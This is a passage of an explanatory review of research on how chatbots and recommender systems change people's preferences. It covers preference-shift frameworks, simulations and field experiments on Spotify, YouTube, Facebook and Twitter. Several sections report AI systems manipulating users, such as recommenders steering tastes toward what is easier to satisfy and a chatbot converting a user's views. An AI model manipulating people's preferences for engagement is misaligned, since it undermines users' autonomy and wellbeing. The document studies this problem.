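| The person's final view | Any manipulation that succeeds counts as good |
| The person's initial view | Old preferences get locked in |
| The views the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help anyone develop better ones |
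| The view at each moment, without altering how views develop | Often leaves nothing for the AI to do |
| The immediate reaction only | Rewards clickbait, which people regret later |
| One view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the views the person could come to hold | Often leaves nothing for the AI to do |

The last rule, ParetoUD, is their own proposal. It allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would do at least as well as if the AI had done nothing. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without harming another. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to both the earlier and later selves, a plain chatbot is worth 3 to the earlier self and 1 to the later self, and a warm one is worth 5 and −1. ParetoUD rejects the warm chatbot because it leaves the later self worse off than doing nothing, even though both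 chatbots have the same total.

This protects people from harm by anyone's standards, but it also lets every self veto an action, including a self that exists only because of manipulation. In Bob's case, the original Bob and the believer disagree so completely that doing nothing is the only option left.

Making the AI plan further ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. An AI that considers only the next reaction has less reason to change Bob, since changing him helps only from the third round on, but it will serve clickbait. An AI that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, because clickbait loses people's trust, but it will change Bob. The steering term has the same problem if users' tastes can change.

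The numbers alone don't determine whether an influence is legitimate. Bob's ratings could equally describe a child who hates piano lessons and later loves playing, and most people would judge that case differently. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a complete theory of whose preferences count.

### Limits on how far an AI may change someone

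One response is to accept that AI will change people and to limit how it does so. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. They would instead let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, within five constraints. The AI shouldn't increase conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper values, change their preferences by more than a limited amount, or make their factual beliefs less accurate. The person should approve of the result when looking back, and the AI should keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

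The limit on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, π, with those under a baseline policy, π₀. The distance *d* between them must stay below a fixed maximum at every step:

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) < \delta_{\max}$$

Another limit applies to the sum of these distances over time. Together, the limits would rule out a rapid conversion like Bob's, even if he later approved of it.

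That protection matters because approval in hindsight is weak evidence on its own. Yao (2026) points out in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction* that a chatbot may feel more useful and attuned to its user as it becomes less responsive to what the user asks. Yao also cites a simulation by Chandra and colleagues in which even an ideally rational user could gradually come to believe something false.

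However, the limit on influence has a gap because the formula compares averages. If a chatbot were equally likely to raise or lower someone's wish for AI company by 10 points, the expected change would be zero and the policy would pass. Limiting the expected size of the change, in either direction, would close this gap.

Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran concede that a comparison with no intervention works badly when someone's preferences are already harmful, as in addiction, because the AI may need to change them a lot to help. For teaching, they suggest a human tutor as the baseline. Their paper contains no experiments and leaves others to choose the maximum, the measure of distance and the baseline. If the cold chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were the baseline, a maximum difference of 5 points in the wish for AI companionship would forbid the warm chatbots,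 while a maximum of 6 would allow them. The framework gives no reason to prefer either maximum.

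## Recommender systems in simulations and field experiments

Recommender systems choose which videos, songs, posts or products to show each person. They learn from what people click, watch or buy, and what they show may in turn change what people want. They were used on a large scale long before chatbots became popular. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates that recommendations drive 35 per cent of product choices on Amazon and 60 per cent of viewing choices on Netflix.

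Simulations of recommender systems often predict that people's interests will narrow or change a lot. Experiments with real users have mostly found smaller effects, partly because they tested only parts of the feedback loop between recommender and user.

### Interests that grow with every click

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, separate two effects that people often confuse. In a filter bubble, the system shows a narrow selection. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure strengthens or weakens the user's interest. Their main assumption in the simulation is that interest in an item changes by a fixed step, δ, each time the system shows it. Interest rises by δ if the user clicks and falls by δ if not. If μ is the current interest and *P* the chance of a click, then:

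$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu}}, \qquad \text{average change in interest} = \delta\,(2P-1)$$

When δ is positive, interest above zero tends to grow and interest below zero tends to fall. If δ is 0.01, the largest step in the simulation, and a user starts with a 73 per cent chance of clicking, that chance rises on average to about 91 per cent after 200 showings and 99 per cent after 500. A starting chance of 27 per cent falls on average to about 9 per cent after 200 showings and below 1 per cent after 500.

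Jiang and colleagues simulated recommender systems that had 100 items, showed five at a time and ran for 5,000 steps. They tried five ways of choosing what to show. With four of them, both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to five items. The fifth chose items at random, and the user's interests changed much more slowly.

The simulation even included a kind of boredom. The steps ranged from −0.01 to 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowered the user's interest. Interest in those items keeps returning towards zero, and a system that ranks by interest soon stops showing them. Boredom with some items therefore doesn't prevent narrowing if interest in others keeps growing.

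A little randomness in the ranking sped up the narrowing because it helped the system find items whose appeal grew faster, though a lot of randomness slowed it down. A steady supply of new items worked better. When the pool grew from 100 to 600 items over 10,000 steps, interests stopped becoming more extreme when items were chosen at random, and nearly stopped under a method that always tries new items first. A method that explores less needed a pool that grew to about 50,000. New items work somewhat like reference data, since they come from outside the loop. But the model treats all items as unrelated, so a new video starts afresh even if it closely resembles an old one.

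### Tastes that move towards what people like

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. They represent a person's taste, *p*, and an item, *q*, as arrows of equal length. The person's rating of the item is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each item, the taste becomes:

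$$p_{t+1} \propto p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q)\,q$$

Here η sets how impressionable the person is. If the system keeps showing the same item, it follows from Dean and Morgenstern's proof that the tangent of the angle shrinks by a factor of 1 + η each time:

$$\tan\theta_t = \frac{\tan\theta_0}{(1+\eta)^t}$$

Suppose η is 0.1 and the person starts 60 degrees away from an item, so their initial rating of it is 0.5. The rating rises to 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty. If someone's initial rating were −0.5, it would fall to −0.97 after twenty showings.

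A recommender can therefore get high ratings by repeating almost anything a person mildly likes, so high ratings are weak evidence that it found what the person wanted. If the system has ten items and shows each of a thousand people the one nearest their tastes, those tastes end up at no more than ten points, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. People shown the same item end up with the same tastes, though the groups can still differ from one another.

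One proposed remedy is to choose items at random from a carefully weighted set. Suppose a person's taste lies midway between two films, each 30 degrees away. Showing one film repeatedly would pull the taste all the way to it, but with a random mixture of the two, the pulls cancel. This works only if each film is less than 45 degrees away, since otherwise a small chance movement towards one film keeps growing. People must also become less impressionable over time, or their tastes never settle. The method also requires knowing the person's original taste, but every item shown to discover that taste also changes it.

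The model leaves out boredom. Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations. This boredom would push tastes away from what the system shows, which is necessary for cycling.

### An incentive to make users easier to satisfy

A recommender that maximises long-term engagement can also gain by moving people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy either because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones.

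One simulation represents users' tastes as points on a circle. The users all start near one point and tend to adopt tastes that they expect the recommendations to satisfy. Users whose tastes lie at two other places on the circle choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. A recommender trained only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree.

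Carroll and colleagues propose adding two scores to ordinary engagement. One judges the chosen items by the user's initial tastes. The other judges them by the tastes the user would have developed with random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender at all. The table shows the results when training gave all three scores equal weight:

| Items judged by | Next-click system | Long-term system | Long-term system with the added scores |
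|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the added scores, the long-term system looked best when judged by users' current tastes but worthless when judged by their original ones. Adding the scores reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept.

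A real platform can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from simulated users' past choices. A system trained on this model's predictions did almost as well, with a total of 15.52. The model scored the unmodified long-term system too high, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it below the modified one.

The simulation shows what such an incentive can do, but it doesn't measure how often real systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the setting so that the recommender would act on the incentive. Their scores can also penalise harmless changes. For example, if someone came to love jazz through good recommendations, that would count as a preference shift. Carroll later studied this problem using dynamic-reward decision processes.

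### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

In April and May 2019, Holtz and colleagues ran a two-week experiment with 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the app. Each user's home screen showed a shelf of ten podcasts. For about half the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic details. The others saw the podcasts most popular with people of their gender, age group and country.

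| Measure | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.9% |
| Number of users who played any podcast | +36.3% |
| Variety of categories for each listener | −11.5% |
| Differences between listeners | +6.0% |

Most people in both groups played nothing, so the first row is a rise from about 8 to 10 streams per 100 users. The third row uses Shannon entropy, which is 0 if someone listens to a single category and 0.69 if they split their time equally between two. Average entropy fell from about 0.62 to 0.55.

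That fall may partly reflect a change in who listened, because personalisation also attracted extra listeners, who may have had narrower tastes to begin with. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have listened either way, and found a similar drop of 0.070. The estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people. If the average includes everyone and counts non-listeners as zero, variety rose by 21.2 per cent. Whether personalisation narrowed listening therefore depends partly on whether a person who used to hear no podcasts and now hears one kind counts as having become narrower.

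The experiment is good evidence that recommendations slightly narrowed what each person listened to, but people's listening also became less alike. Other experiments have had the opposite result. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lee and Hosanagar in which recommendations left the variety of each person's choices unchanged or slightly higher but made people's choices more alike. For example, if four people each buy a different product, and a recommender then leads all of them to buy the same two, each person's purchases become more varied while the group's become less varied.

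Personalisation also affected podcasts that people found elsewhere in the app. Those streams rose by 10.5 per cent and their variety fell by 3.3 per cent, which might mean that tastes had changed. But the effects shrank quickly after the experiment and some disappeared. The later weeks are harder to interpret because Spotify gave everyone the personalised shelf in late May.

No feedback loop could develop in Spotify's experiment, because the company fixed each person's ten recommendations beforehand and removed the shelf showing them once that person had played or followed a podcast. The results show that a personalised selection can narrow what people hear, but not whether the narrowing would grow as the system learned from new choices.

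### Partisan videos on YouTube

Studies of YouTube's recommendations have reached conflicting conclusions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users, and another, covering 800 political channels, that found more recommendations for mainstream and neutral content. A partisan recommendation doesn't by itself show that the system made anyone's viewing more partisan, because the person might have watched something at least as partisan without it.

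Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, compared users' real viewing with viewing that only followed recommendations. They took the viewing histories of 125 users, 93 of them viewers of far-right content, from a panel of 87,988 Americans. For each user, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos from that user's history. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the history, while the other three followed recommendations. Of these three, one chose the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

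The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, and the gap was largest for those who watched the most far-right videos. For the top sidebar video, the estimated gap was 0.029 when none of the first 60 videos were far-right, on a scale where 0 is non-partisan. Each far-right video among those 60 added about 0.003, so 30 would add about 0.09. The accounts' viewing also didn't become steadily more extreme as they followed more recommendations.

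In a second experiment, some accounts switched from far-right videos to moderate ones. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right content within about 30 videos, whether the account had previously watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history. The homepage changed more slowly.

These results show none of the failures, and the recommender had a moderating effect for heavy partisan viewers. They apply to the period after YouTube changed its system in 2019. A more basic limit is that automated accounts have no tastes to change. Earlier recommendations may also have influenced the real users' histories, so what looks like a person's own preference could partly result from years on YouTube.

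For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, people watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, some participants could choose from three recommendations that shared its political leaning and one that opposed it, while the others could choose from two that shared it and two that opposed it. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

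The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered could alone explain these effects.

Attitudes hardly changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most results were indistinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, slanted recommendations made conservatives' attitudes 0.03 more conservative and shifted the attitudes of moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment gave some people increasingly extreme videos without letting them choose, and also produced no substantial change in attitudes.

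Liu and colleagues also examined transcripts of the videos that YouTube actually recommended. For extreme videos, YouTube's recommendations were slightly more moderate on average, which counts against the idea that it leads most viewers step by step to extremes. Liu and colleagues don't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

### Feeds on Facebook and Twitter

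*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a field experiment during the 2020 US presidential election that cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw more from sources on the other side and less uncivil language. The experiment found no detectable change in eight measures of their attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

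Like-minded sources supplied most of what Americans saw on Facebook, but political information and news made up only a small part of it. This may help explain why reducing exposure to like-minded sources had so little effect. Many participants had also probably had that exposure for years, so reducing it during the experiment may not have undone any effects it had already had.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest sign of a poor state that a recommender and its users both sustain. In February 2023, the researchers collected, for each of 806 Twitter users, the first ten posts chosen by Twitter's algorithm and the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and reposts. Participants then rated the posts from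 both sets in random order.

The posts that Twitter's algorithm selected contained more emotion and more hostility towards political opponents, and left people feeling worse about those opponents. Participants did not prefer the political posts it selected. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. Users could therefore keep rewarding a feed with their attention even though they would choose something else if asked.

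This resembles a mediocre stable state, although a comparison at one moment can't show how it arose or whether it will last. Milli and colleagues assembled a third set from the posts that participants said they most wanted to see. This set contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's side, so asking people what they want might reduce one problem while making another worse.

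### Creators who chase the ranking

The people who make the content also adapt, alongside the recommender and its users. Holtz and colleagues note that the variety in what people consume affects whether producers do best with many cheap niche programmes or a few expensive popular ones. *Estimating ideology and polarization in European countries using Facebook data* observes that political parties want their posts to reach as many people as possible. The parties don't control the platform's algorithm, but they can adjust their posts to it.

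Competitive coevolution describes creators and platforms better than it describes platforms and users. A creator gains when a misleading headline attracts clicks, but the platform loses if disappointed readers leave. The platform can respond by ranking posts according to surveys of what people valued. However, survey answers are much rarer than clicks, which makes them harder to predict.

A simple example shows how this could produce cycling. Suppose clickbait gains a creator 3,000 views when the platform ranks by clicks and loses the creator 1,000 views when it ranks by surveys. Creators then prefer clickbait unless the platform uses surveys more than three-quarters of the time. Suppose also that surveys are worth their cost only when clickbait makes up more than a quarter of posts. If the platform starts by ranking by clicks, clickbait spreads until the platform switches to surveys. Creators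 then abandon clickbait, surveys no longer seem worth their cost, the platform goes back to clicks, and clickbait returns.

A platform could break this cycle by keeping its defences after clickbait has become rare, much as a coevolutionary algorithm can keep an archive of old opponents. Creators would then need new tricks, which would lead to an arms race.

YouTube's changes in 2019 may have been part of such a chase. Liu and colleagues consider it possible that earlier versions of its recommender radicalized people and that YouTube fixed the problem after criticism. But the experiments described here weren't designed to detect a chase. Similarly, Milli and colleagues point out that a 2020 experiment with Facebook and Instagram feeds, which found no significant effect on polarization, couldn't capture changes in what people post.

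### Why simulations find stronger effects

Each study of real platforms let only part of the system adapt:

| Study | What could change during the study | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Podcasts on Spotify | Listeners | Each person's ten recommendations |
| Automated accounts on YouTube | YouTube's recommendations | The accounts' rules for choosing videos |
| Website resembling YouTube | Viewers, for about 23 minutes | The stock of videos |
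| Facebook during the 2020 election | Participants and what they saw | Most other people's feeds |
| Timelines on Twitter | Nothing, since it compared posts at one moment | Users, ranking and posts |

Simulations let tastes and recommendations change together for thousands of steps, and Jiang and colleagues ran theirs for 5,000. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, participants watched at most five videos. In a field experiment on Spotify, people given personalised recommendations played an average of about 0.1 podcasts each over two weeks.

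Simulated users also get all their tastes from the recommender, whereas real people are influenced by friends, jobs and other sources of news. According to Liu and colleagues, one study of web browsing found that people often reach YouTube videos through links on other sites. Another found that viewers of extreme channels tend to subscribe to them already. These outside influences can keep tastes stable, as reference data does for a model.

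Experiments can miss effects that spread between people. Suppose a new feed directly moves a person's attitude by 1 point, and each 1-point change in their friends' average attitude moves it by another 0.6 points. Changing one person's feed would move that person by 1 point, while changing everyone's would move each person by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 points. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few scattered people would measure only the 1-point effect.

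Whether small effects matter in the long run also depends heavily on how long they last. A shift of 0.01 per session would be too small for Liu and colleagues' experiments to detect reliably. It would add up to 0.5 after 50 sessions, half the length of their scale, if nothing faded, but could never exceed 0.1 if a tenth of the accumulated shift faded between sessions. Effects faded rapidly on Spotify, which suggests that some don't last long, although podcasts may differ from politics.

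The gap between simulations and experiments therefore doesn't show that the simulations are wrong, but it is strong evidence against the idea that recommendations quickly transform most people's political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about tastes, because the YouTube and Facebook experiments mainly measured attitudes, whereas the simulations concern what people like to consume. The Spotify experiment measured consumption and did find narrowing.

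Simulations can't fill the gap by themselves either. Jiang and colleagues prove that interests reach extremes under mild conditions, but their weaker theorem allows unlimited time and applies even to interests that are always pulled back towards the middle. A better test would randomly assign whole communities to different recommenders for a year or more, let the systems keep learning, and measure tastes again after the experiment ended. That would also give creators who mainly serve one community time to adapt.

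### Personal feeds and shared chatbots

Recommenders usually give each person a separate feed, so one person's interests can narrow while the population stays varied, as on Spotify. Chatbot users mostly share one model, which can discuss almost any subject but does so in a similar style and with similar opinions for everyone. Chatbots are therefore more likely to produce the pattern that Lee and Hosanagar found, in which individuals get as much variety as before but the group becomes more alike.

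Chatbots with memory reduce this difference. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use a personal assistant more when it estimates their values accurately, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. A user and an assistant can therefore agree perfectly while drifting away from what would serve the user, and no drop in use would reveal the problem. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. It is another possible mediocre stable state, though so far it has appeared only in a mathematical model.

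Recommenders select from what other people have made, while chatbots write their own answers. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, mode collapse happens because the stock of items is limited and people move towards the nearest one. A system that wrote something matching a person's taste exactly would leave that taste unchanged. But it could instead write an answer slightly away from that taste, then another a little further in the same direction, and so lead the person almost anywhere. A recommender can do this only if someone has already made suitable content for each step.

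A ranked feed can be compared with a simple alternative, such as the latest posts from accounts a person follows. Milli and colleagues used this comparison to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of people's choices about whom to follow. A chatbot has no such neutral version, because every answer has some style and emphasis. Experiments can compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, but it is harder to determine how a person's tastes would have developed with a chatbot that had no influence on them.
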